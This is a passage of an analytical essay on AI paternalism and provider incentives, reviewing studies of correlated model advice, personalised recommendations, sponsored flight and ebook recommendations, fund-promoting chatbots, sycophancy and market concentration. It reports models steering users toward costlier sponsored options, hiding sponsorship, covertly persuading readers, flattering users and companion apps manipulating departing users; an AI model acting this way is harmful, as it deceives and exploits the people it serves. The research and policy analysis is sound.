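Van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, compared the top-voted comment on each of 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum with replies from four inexpensive, widely used models. On a scale where higher scores mean more talk of leaving relative to staying, the comments scored 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40. On 153 posts where commenters overwhelmingly favoured leaving, the comments scored 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57. One woman wrote that her husband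 monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her to start making an exit plan, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

If that is the wrong advice for people with controlling partners, a great many of them are getting it at once. But Reddit isn't a reliable standard either, because its voting system rewards blunt, confident comments. The forum may be a monoculture of its own that tells too many people to leave. Among the models, DeepSeek's score for leaving was nearly twice GPT-4.1-nano's, so a woman's choice of assistant could affect the advice she got.

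The two Reddit studies seem to conflict, since Chen and colleagues found that models put growth ahead of connection, and van Nuenen found them reluctant to tell people to leave. Both findings can be true, because a model might choose leaving in most dilemmas when it has to pick, and still recommend it less often than Reddit does. It might also pick one option when it can give only one answer, but hedge when it writes a full reply. So these studies don't make clear which way a shared outlook would push people, even if models have one.

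### Whether personalisation preserves variety

An assistant that adapted to each user should make people's choices more varied again. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing people's own choices with choices AI agents made for them. In the main experiment, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. A generic agent then chose the same number of items without any information about the person, and a personalised agent did so using a summary of the person's ChatGPT history.

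| Compared with people's own choices | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the items were | Much less unusual (−2.20) | More unusual (+0.74) |
| Spread across genres | Wider (+0.29) | About the same |
| How much the items differed from each other | More (+0.29) | Less (−0.18) |

The figures are in standard deviations. Personalisation more than offset the tendency to recommend the same popular films to everyone, but it narrowed each person's selection. Similarly, an assistant with data on how much its user likes noodles might steer her away from the restaurants everyone else goes to, but give her less variety by booking the same noodle bar every Friday.

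An earlier study by the same team used the Facebook pages that 1,000 people had followed. Both agents chose pages that were more popular than a random draw from the person's own list. The personalised agent favoured popular pages less than the generic agent did, but it narrowed the range of topics more.

The narrowing was worse when agents chose one item at a time, as an assistant that books a restaurant each week would. It was also worse when they relied on the person's past choices in the same category. Most personalised agents also failed to reflect how adventurous people were. Someone who had picked an unusually varied set of films was no more likely to get a varied set from her agent.

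Reordering the list had very little effect. Before any agent chose for them, participants browsed the items in random order, in an order ChatGPT had picked for everyone, or in one it had picked for them personally. Their choices were almost equally unusual and varied in all three cases. This is somewhat reassuring about assistants that only sort restaurants, although these participants could easily see all 150 items and had to choose at least 10. Delegating the choice to an agent had a much larger effect.

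But variety is only a proxy for welfare. Someone who loves noodles may be happier eating them for dinner 50 times a year than trying restaurants across the city. The participants didn't watch the films the agents chose, so the study can't show whether they would have enjoyed those films more or less than the ones they chose themselves.

### Human advice is correlated too

In practice, advice from different friends is not fully independent. In a housing boom, a million people who each ask a different relative may all hear that prices only go up. Bestselling diet books and popular newspaper columns give the same advice to huge numbers of readers. Hedden and Raghavan point out that human recruiters also share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating those with a foreign accent.

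Models may have learned some of their shared mistakes from people. Spiro sorted the forecasting questions into five subjects and found that the models overestimated the chance of events most in the same subjects where human forecasters had done so before ChatGPT existed (a correlation of 0.87). With only five subjects, this could be luck, but it suggests that an assistant may confirm a user's misconception if it is a common one.

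Whether AI paternalism makes people's outcomes more correlated depends on which human paternalist it replaces. When a government sets one pension default for a whole country, everyone's outcome already depends on a single judgement, and a personal assistant that treated each worker differently could make those outcomes less correlated. If three or four models replaced a million sisters and doctors as advisers, outcomes would probably become more correlated.

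A single model could also draw on many opinions. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. The firms hired worse people when they all used one imperfect set of scores than when each made its own independent estimate, but they did best when they all used the average of those estimates. An assistant could in principle pool advice in the same way, though someone would have to collect the separate judgements first.

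A developer can also prompt a model for variety. When Zhang and colleagues took four ordinary replies from a model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. When they prompted the model to write four replies representing diverse values, this rose to 60%. Models can therefore produce a wider range of views than they usually do, and an assistant could show a user several and let her pick. That would make the assistant more useful, but a paternalist would still have to decide which view to steer her towards.

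Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove that training more models on the same data set prevents only some shared mistakes. If a model gets a case wrong because of random choices made during training, training more versions with fresh random choices can make it much less likely that they all fail. But more versions don't help if the data contain nothing about people like the user. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a particular combination of illness and pension. A sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody with that combination, and every model trained on that sample may then give such a person the same bad advice. With a sample of 5,000, the chance of including nobody with that combination falls to under 1%.

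### From similar answers to similar lives

Nearly all these studies measured what models produced, not what people then did. Spiro's is an exception. He took 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and checked whether the site's forecasts moved towards the models' answers after the launch. They did slightly, but only about as much as one would expect from forecasters learning more about the events. The study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users were also far more accurate than the models he tested, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers. People asking about a divorce or a pension may be more willing to defer, as three-quarters of participants in the UK advice trial said they were.

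Assistants that adapt their advice to each user may also keep users' lives from converging. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, for example, the model suggested much smaller donations in conversation than when the researchers asked it directly. If developers make assistants less sycophantic, each user may get more honest advice, but an assistant's own mistakes will reach more people unchanged. A paternalistic assistant's mistakes will also reach more people unchanged, because it has to hold to its own view of what is good for someone when she disagrees.

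To find out whether shared advice makes lives more alike, researchers would have to compare groups instead of individuals. They could give all the final-year students in some schools the same careers assistant, divide those in other schools among several assistants, and leave a third set of schools without any. Several years later, they would compare how widely the students spread across occupations and how many trained for jobs that were already full.

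## Commercial incentives and the exploitation of users

The shared mistakes in the previous section were accidental and profited nobody. But a provider can make money from its users' bad choices, and a good model of their weaknesses helps it do so.

Suppose an assistant can predict that a woman who is saving for a car will order a takeaway whenever she gets home after eight. Its provider could use the prediction to hide restaurant adverts from her at that hour, or it could sell a delivery company the chance to advertise to her then. More data about her would make either plan work better. Only the first would be paternalism, so a welfarist who wants to let assistants steer people has to ask how often providers would choose the second.

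### How much a provider would take

In the earlier savings example, each worker's loss was the square of her error, and correcting every error exactly cut the average loss from 16 to zero. Suppose now that the system knows each worker's best rate, but its provider earns *λ* for every point it moves her above that rate, perhaps as commission on a pension fund. Suppose also that her loss costs the provider just as much as it costs her, because unhappy customers complain and cancel. If it moves her *x* points, its profit is

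*λx* − *x*²,

which is highest at *x* = *λ*/2.

| Commission per point (*λ*) | Points from her best rate (*x*) | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 | 6 | 36 |

When *λ* is 8, her loss is 16, so the steering cancels the whole gain from perfect correction. With a higher commission, she would on average be better off without the system, even though it can identify exactly what is best for her.

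The assumption that the provider bears a user's whole loss is optimistic. If users notice only half of what they lose, the provider maximises 8*x* − *x*²/2 and moves them 8 points, and they lose 64. If angry users warn their friends, so that the provider loses twice as much as the users do, it moves them only 2 points and they lose 4. A provider that can tell careful users from careless ones can therefore treat the careful ones well and exploit the rest.

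Greater accuracy may not help users either. Suppose random errors in the system add 7 to each worker's loss, and she will leave if her total loss goes above 16. The provider can then move her at most 3 points, since 3² + 7 = 16. If better data removes the random errors, the provider can move her 4 points, since 4² = 16. If the commission is high enough that it moves her the full 4 points, she is no better off, and the provider has kept the benefit of the better data.

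### Paid placement

The most familiar way to profit from steering users is to let sellers pay for recommendations. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking site. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the one from a sponsoring airline cost nearly twice as much. The site's instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsors but didn't require it. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

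The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed disadvantaged (49%). This could reflect consideration for poorer users, since the extra cost hurts them more, but a seller charging each customer as much as they would put up with would produce the same pattern.

In another test, users asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The models' responses contained no detectable lies about prices or flight times, but those that mentioned a sponsored alternative left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. When the sponsors were payday lenders and the user was short of money, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsor in 71% of cases.

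Instructions to put the customer first made many models more likely to do so. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest. A company therefore can't assume that such instructions will make its assistant put customers first.

Users may be able to protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test in *Just Ask for a Table*, using ten models that anyone can download and two from OpenAI. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, but only 1% of the time when the user asked for the table first. This defence is easy, but it works only if the user knows to ask and the assistant lists the cheaper flight.

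Neither study involved real customers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether such steering works on people. They randomly designated a fifth of the books in a catalogue of about 5,500 ebooks as sponsored, then asked 2,012 American readers to choose one from the catalogue. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

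| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The persuasive chatbots seem to have worked less by praising sponsored books than by playing down the others. People were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them briefly and flatly. An assistant could do the same with restaurants while still showing the user every option.

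These readers were not obviously worse off. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom a chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as those who had used the search page. When Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were probably as good as the rest. Real sponsors may be promoting worse products. The economics site ProMarket describes an experiment in which people who relied on conversational AI for shopping advice tended to spend more without getting better products.

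### A better fund and a worse one

The harm is easier to measure when one option is worse for everybody in the same position. In the University of Bayreuth study *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to invest play money, convertible into a few pounds, in one of two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% at the end. The other charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%. Before any growth, someone who invested 100 units at a time would keep 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 of them with the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with the second. At that amount, the second fund was better whatever the index did. For anyone investing less than about 67 units at a time, the first was better.

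The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, identified the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. In the experiment, they instead told it to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. Some investors talked to a human who earned a commission if the investor picked a particular fund. The table shows how many investors chose the fund that was better for them.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
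|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot provided by a "bank" that could gain | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The same chatbot, knowing the same things about an investor's plans, could therefore correct her mistake or cause one. Being good at the task offered little protection. People who invested larger amounts chose correctly 88% of the time on their own, but less than half the time when a chatbot promoted the wrong fund.

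These figures also show how often an adviser's interests must match the investor's for the advice to help on average. For the two chatbot groups combined, the chatbot would have to promote the better fund more than about 54% of the time. The threshold is 48% for human advisers who are ordinary people and 58% for professionals, though the 58% figure is uncertain because only 200 investors talked to a professional. More data about investors wouldn't make an adviser's interests match theirs more often.

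The stakes were low, because someone who invested 100 units lost only about 2% by picking the wrong fund. People choosing a real pension might be more careful, but over 30 years they would also lose much more to high fees.

### Approval and time

A provider can gain from poor advice even without a sponsor. If it trains its assistant on users' ratings, or earns more when users come back, it may unintentionally reward flattery.

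Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her colleagues studied sycophancy in a 2026 paper in *Science*. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they gave 11 models requests for personal advice, including 2,000 based on Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the user 49% more often than humans did, and endorsed harmful or illegal behaviour 47% of the time. When someone admitted to pretending to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, one model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

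More than 2,400 people talked about a conflict to either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. Those who got the sycophantic model trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They also became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. Yet people rated both kinds of model as equally objective. The study shows that a provider could attract users with advice that makes them less willing to mend a quarrel, but it measured only what people said straight after a conversation, so it doesn't show whether they lost friends as a result.

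OpenAI had already released a model with this fault. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it praised even their worst ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but people in small trials had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI went ahead. The update illustrates the problem with proxy measures, because it raised the model's score while making its advice worse.

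Companies that offer AI friends or partners have a further reason to exploit users, because they may earn more the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that nearly a quarter of users of three such apps say goodbye before they leave. A goodbye reveals that the user is about to go, and some apps respond with emotional manipulation. Most people would feel rude leaving just after a friend had asked why they were going so soon, and some may feel the same with a chatbot.

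The study found no such manipulation in Flourish, the well-being app that Cachia and colleagues tested on students, so companies can avoid it. But an app may make leaving hard even without manipulating users when they say goodbye. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer chatbot made people sadder when conversations ended.

### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August the adverts were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, reports a total of 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers and 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users.

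OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the limits:

- Only adults on the Free and Go plans see adverts. People on the free plan can opt out in return for fewer messages a day.
- Adverts don't influence answers, and ChatGPT labels them and keeps them visually separate.
- Adverts don't appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics.
- Advertisers can't see chats or personal details, only totals such as the number of clicks.

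In October OpenAI said that its checks help keep adverts out of conversations with emotionally vulnerable people, as *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the company also uses one set of models and code to write the answer and a separate set to search for suitable adverts, hold an auction, and place the winner below the reply.

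If this works as described, it rules out the arrangement that Wu and colleagues tested, in which the same model gave the advice and did the selling. But OpenAI still uses people's past chats to choose adverts unless they turn this off, so what a user tells ChatGPT about her weakness for takeaways could help a delivery company reach her. The limits on sensitive topics also apply to conversations rather than products, so WeightWatchers, one of the advertisers whose results OpenAI cited in October, could presumably advertise to somebody who had asked for a recipe.

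In September OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an advert. These agents are much closer to the persuasive chatbots in the ebook study. People who click on an advert know they are dealing with a business, but knowing about the sponsorship made little difference in that study.

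Other companies have made different choices about advertising. Since May 2025, Google has shown adverts on desktop computers in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of adverts and that advertisers would not influence its answers, though it did not rule out changing this policy.

### Whether good advice pays

Providers could reply that exploiting users is bad for business, particularly if users pay for a subscription they can cancel. The GPT-4o update supports this reply, since complaints got it withdrawn within days. People also have some sense of when advice is bad. In the Bayreuth experiment, investors rated their satisfaction with the chatbot at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

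But that drop is small given how many of them the advice misled. A company's reputation suffers only for what users notice, and hardly anyone noticed the covert chatbot in the ebook study. A company that relies on subscriptions has less reason to sell recommendations, but it still has a reason to flatter users, because the people who talked to Cheng's sycophantic models wanted to come back.

Human advisers have conflicts of interest too. Greubel and colleagues cite a study in which Indian life-insurance agents on commission recommended policies that were strictly worse than others on offer. Chatbots are also not always more persuasive than people. A review of 121 randomised trials, cited in Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, found that AI was about as good as humans at changing attitudes and behaviour.

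AI is riskier than human advisers because a company can control it more easily. A bank that wants thousands of advisers to sell a bad fund has to pay them commission, and some may refuse or talk to a journalist. With a chatbot, the bank only has to change an instruction. But AI is also easier to check. Greubel and colleagues could ask GPT-5 mini about the two funds 1,000 times, which no human adviser would agree to.

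A more hopeful reply is that users will have AI on their side too. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that algorithms could help people see through sellers' tricks, and an assistant could question a Sponsored Agent for its user, add up the hidden fees and look for a cheaper rival. The comparison-table result is encouraging because the table worked even with models instructed to favour sponsors. However, this protection depends on who pays for the user's assistant, since one paid for by sellers would also promote their products.

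### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to require, but it did little in these experiments. With labels and a warning, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored ebook, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling investors that the bank might gain from their choice had no measurable effect, although they didn't know which fund it gained from. The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but Greubel and colleagues point out that this doesn't reveal whose interests the AI serves.

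The evidence for separating advice from sales is better. When the ebook chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, people chose the sponsored books about as often as they did on the search page. Most of the effect therefore came from persuasion, which separation is meant to prevent. In the savings model, separation sets *λ* to zero for the system that gives the advice.

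Outsiders might not notice if a provider quietly ended the separation, though. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing a model to work adverts into its answers lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%, so ordinary quality tests could easily miss the change. Separation also doesn't stop a provider from flattering users or favouring its own products, just as Schwab profited from its clients' cash without needing an advertiser.

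A duty of loyalty, which is a legal obligation to put a client's interests ahead of one's own, would cover more of these cases. US investment advisers already have one. American brokers have a related duty to act in their retail customers' best interest when they recommend securities, and they can't satisfy it by disclosure alone. The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, forbids firms from giving staff incentives to recommend one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a comparable limit applies to programming an AI to favour a product. They also propose that if two products offer the same benefits and one always leaves the client with less, a firm should recommend that one only if it records a reason specific to that client.

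This works for index funds, but few personal decisions include an option that is worse for everybody. If an assistant advised the woman who is saving for a car to skip dinner with her sister, a court could hardly rule that it was disloyal from the advice alone. The court could more easily examine the provider's conduct, such as whether the provider took money from a restaurant chain or trained the assistant to keep her talking. A duty to serve her "best interests" could also give a provider an excuse to overrule her. The law could avoid that by defining loyalty as serving her stated aims.

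Enforcing any of these rules would require outside audits, and Salvi and colleagues call for auditors to examine both the instructions companies give their models and how the models behave. Such tests are easy to get wrong. When Maier and colleagues first repeated the flight experiment, a limit on the length of the scoring model's output made the rate of sponsored recommendations appear to be 5%, whereas the original results implied about 65%. Auditors should therefore publish their code as well as their findings.

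An auditor should also send the same request from different invented users, some who check every fee and others who never do, to see whether the careless ones get worse recommendations. This would directly test whether a provider was using what it knew about people against them. But an auditor who saw only the answers would struggle to tell why an assistant flatters people. To find a training signal like the one behind the GPT-4o update, the auditor would need access to the company's training records.

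## A few companies setting the rules for billions of users

If an auditor reports that an assistant flatters its users, only the provider can change how it behaves, and it can do so for everyone at once. ChatGPT has more weekly users than any country has people, except India and China. One company's decision about when its assistant should warn, refuse or keep quiet can therefore affect more people than almost any national law.

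### How concentrated the market is

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in late September, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Rivals are hard to compare because companies count users differently. Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini in May, but the research firm Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. Using the same method, Sensor Tower estimated about 1.1 billion for ChatGPT and 245 million for Anthropic's Claude. Meta said Meta AI had reached a billion monthly users by May 2025, but it had built the assistant into apps that billions of people already used, such as WhatsApp and Instagram.

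Market shares also depend on the measure. The website and app shares in the table come from 林's *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (2026), and the share of sessions comes from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to generative AI websites, October | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| AI assistant apps, end of May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
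| Web and app sessions on six chatbots, September | Over 81% | – | – |

The session count gives more weight to people who open an assistant many times a day, which may be why ChatGPT's lead looks so much larger. But the market is concentrated on any of these measures. Competition authorities often square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. The three website shares alone give

55.7² + 24.2² + 11.5² ≈ 3,820,

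and US merger guidelines from 2023 treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

None of these figures measures how many people use open-weight models on their own computers. Anyone can download and run such a model, so this use doesn't appear in website visits or app statistics. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, for teams that wanted to run and customise models themselves. Someone who uses an open model through another company's app still depends on that company's rules.

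### What the companies' rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can switch off the "root" rules at the top during a conversation, but a user can change the guidelines at the bottom by asking for something different. OpenAI (2025) puts as many rules as possible at the bottom, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

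Under the October 2025 version, an assistant may object when a request goes against the user's interests, but should respect her final decision. The rules for agents are stricter. An agent must stay within the tasks, costs and side effects the user has agreed to, even when exceeding them seems to be in her interest. An agent with permission to book dinner therefore couldn't cancel the booking to protect her savings, however sure it was that she would later be grateful. If models follow this rule, it excludes most of the unrequested action a welfarist might want from a well-informed agent.

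OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, which both added rules about teenagers. But OpenAI had already made one exception for adults in October 2025, when it added a root rule on "real-world ties". The rule discourages assistants from saying or doing things that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on AI. A lonely user who wants an assistant as her only confidant can't turn it off. The rule may well be good for her, since people who gave up AI for two weeks in an earlier trial became less lonely. But OpenAI has also made a judgement about how she should live without asking her.

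OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI doesn't train models to obey or reject instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Deciding that people shouldn't rely on an AI for companionship is a narrower judgement of the same kind, which is a little awkward for the company.

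Anthropic relies more on Claude's own weighing of values. In January it rewrote Claude's "constitution", which describes the values it wants Claude to have (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). A critic at Lawfare counts at least fourteen competing values in the document, in no particular order, including autonomy, self-determination and individual well-being, and complains that Anthropic gives Claude little help in balancing them.

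Suppose a user wants to put her whole car deposit into one company's shares. Under OpenAI's approach, the assistant should warn her and then accept her decision. An assistant that balances autonomy against well-being might do the same, but might push harder if she seemed to be in a crisis. Weighing values case by case can suit unusual people better than a rule does, but it also makes an assistant harder to predict, and harder to criticise when it treats two similar users differently.

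In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. Outsiders could then argue from a text that Anthropic didn't write. This would help more with questions about privacy or discrimination than with how often someone should eat out, which human rights law doesn't determine.

The Model Spec and Claude's constitution are good evidence of what OpenAI and Anthropic intend. But OpenAI admits that the models people use don't yet fully match the Model Spec, and Anthropic admits that Claude's answers may not always fit the constitution. Showing how the assistants behave requires tests and conversation records.

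### Teenagers, and adults who look like teenagers

The clearest case of a provider restricting people for their own good is ChatGPT's treatment of teenagers. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, having first shown the principles to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. With teenagers, the assistant should refuse immersive roleplay that is violent or sexualised or that involves self-harm. It should also refuse to help them hide harmful behaviour. When there is a credible risk, it should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults.

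Few critics of paternalism object to protecting children, and Mill said his principle did not cover them. But OpenAI has to work out which ChatGPT users are children. When it introduced age prediction in January 2026, it said the system used signals such as how long an account had existed and what times of day its owner was active. Users whose age was unclear would get the teenage settings, and adults could restore full access by proving their age, for example with a selfie.

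Even a fairly accurate system could restrict a lot of adults. Suppose that 120 million of 1.2 billion users are teenagers, and that the system correctly identifies 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. It would restrict 108 million teenagers and 54 million adults, so a third of the people with teenage settings would be adults. The other 12 million teenagers would get the adult version.

These error rates are invented, but any real system faces the same trade-off. The welfarist formula from earlier can set the threshold. If protecting a teenager does nine times as much good as mistakenly restricting an adult does harm, a welfarist should restrict anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a teenager. Most people just above that threshold would be adults. OpenAI has to make a choice like this for everybody, because treating doubtful cases as adults would put more teenagers at risk.

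An adult mistaken for a minor can appeal with a selfie, but she has to give more personal information to a system that has just misjudged her from the information it had. A selfie doesn't help a 17-year-old novelist who thinks the restriction on violent roleplay is silly, because the novelist objects to the rule and the system has the age right.

### A state, an adviser and a provider

To judge whether paternalism is riskier from an AI provider than from humans, we can compare the provider with a state that taxes sugary drinks and an adviser who manages people's savings.

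| | State | Human adviser | AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Everyone in one country | Perhaps a few hundred clients | Up to a billion people or more |
| Visibility of the steering | High for laws and taxes, lower for defaults | Clients know who is advising them but not always why | Published principles, but often no sign of steering within an answer |
| Accountability | Voters, courts and the press | Clients, employers and regulators | Customers, investors, the press and general law |
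| Appeal | Courts and tribunals | Complaints bodies and courts | Mostly the provider's own procedures |
| Exit | Moving abroad | Finding another adviser | Opening a rival app, usually without the old one's memory |
| Speed of change | Months or years | The next meeting | Hours or days |

The provider does better than a state or a financial adviser on some rows. People can leave ChatGPT much more easily than they can leave France, and OpenAI has written more about how its assistant should treat people than most financial advisers have about how they should treat clients.

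AI companies can reverse mistakes quickly, but they can also make them without most users knowing. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within three days, much faster than any legislature could repeal a bad law. On 10 January 2026, while shortening some of GPT-5.2's thinking times, OpenAI accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting too, which people choose when they want longer thinking. It restored the old level 25 days later, on 4 February, according to its release notes. If a provider accidentally made its assistant warn people slightly more often about their spending, users would find the change even harder to detect, because they have no such setting to check.

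Providers can also replace the model that gives the advice. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before it retired GPT-4o in February. When it retired GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations continued automatically with newer models. A user who had slowly learned when to distrust the old model's advice would have had to learn this again for the new model.

Suppose human advisers and an AI provider each wrongly steer 10% of a million people. If nobody notices the advisers' mistakes for five years, they cause 500,000 person-years of bad steering. The provider's mistake causes only about 820 if the provider discovers and corrects it after three days, but 500,000 if it also takes five years to show up.

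At the same error rate, AI is therefore the safer paternalist for mistakes that people notice quickly, such as absurd flattery. It has no such advantage for mistakes they notice slowly, such as a bad pension plan, and making the same errors across many users could make the result worse. Reaching more users increases the total harm but doesn't by itself increase the risk to any one user.

The comparison gives the provider's critics a stronger case on whether people can see a rule and challenge it. Someone who thinks a sugar tax is unfair can find the law, see who voted for it and campaign against it, but a user whose assistant keeps listing the noodle bar first may not know that anyone chose that order.

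### Power that nobody has to misuse

So far the comparison has counted harm to individual users. Some political philosophers think the main problem with automated influence is instead the structure of power it creates. Automated influence means using AI to analyse people's data and then target them with messages or options meant to change their behaviour.

Suppose an assistant gets 100 million users to spend $10 less a month on eating out. No single user is affected enough to have much to complain about, and many may be pleased. But restaurants lose $12 billion a year in sales, and a few employees at the company have made an economic decision that a parliament would normally make.

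Individual consent doesn't remove this power. A company can learn how people behave from the minority who share their data freely, then apply those lessons to everyone else, using details that people can't avoid revealing. A user gains little by refusing to share more data unless she stops using the service. If only a few people refuse, the company can influence the population almost as well as before.

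The republican theory of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit did much to revive, goes further. It holds that a person is unfree if somebody else has unchecked power to interfere in her life, even if they never use it. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. A provider that can rewrite its assistant's rules whenever it likes has some of this power over people who depend on the assistant, even if every rule so far has been good for them. This objection is different from the complaint about disrespect, because it applies even if the provider thinks highly of its users' judgement.

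Republicans can therefore accept a restriction from one source and reject it from another. A limit on late-night gambling might be acceptable if citizens could challenge it in court and vote out the government that imposed it. If a provider imposed the same limit, users would have to hope that its intentions stayed good.

A welfarist will reply that power nobody uses does no harm. But she should still care about what might happen to it. If there is a 2% chance each year that new owners, a cash shortage or a hostile government will turn the assistant against its users, the chance that this happens within 20 years is

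1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

An assistant that is safe to depend on today could therefore be too risky to depend on for a lifetime. Republicans and welfarists would both want limits on the provider, but republicans would want them even if the 2% were zero.

Giving the power to a government wouldn't obviously help. A government that set the rules for every assistant would be more accountable than a company, at least in a democracy, but it would also gain influence over the daily decisions of people it can already tax and imprison.

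### Choice, open models and doing nothing

One reply is that users can switch to another assistant. Claude's share of website traffic rose from 2.3% to 11.5% in a year, and Gemini's from 13.6% to 24.2%. ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistant apps had fallen below half for the first time by the end of May (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). These changes would be hard to explain if users couldn't switch, although some may have added a second assistant without giving up the first.

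In its Model Spec, OpenAI gives companies that build products on its models broad freedom to restrict users, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules will lose out in an open market. Competition works better against heavy-handed paternalism, which annoys people, than against steering that nobody notices. It also fails if all the large providers adopt the same rule, whether because they share a view of what is good for people or because they fear the same lawsuits.

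Open models weaken a provider's power in a different way. Once a user has downloaded one, nobody can retire it or secretly change its instructions. But the developer's training still shapes its advice, which doesn't necessarily serve the user any better. The ten downloadable models in the flight test recommended the sponsored flight nearly half the time when their instructions favoured the sponsor. Many people also lack the hardware or patience to run a good model at home. Open models still limit how badly a provider can treat these people, because a rival could offer the same model with better rules.

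ChatGPT users can also adjust the assistant's tone and warmth, and under the Model Spec they can override most defaults with an ordinary request. That is an advantage over a sugar tax. But the provider chooses which settings exist and what their defaults are, and people tend to keep defaults, as over 95% of the Indian brokerage's clients did.

A more basic reply from defenders of AI paternalism is that doing nothing is also a policy. An assistant that never mentions a user's savings when she books dinner is following a rule too, and that rule may leave her without the car. If a billion people would benefit from a warning, a provider that withholds it out of modesty has still decided for all of them.

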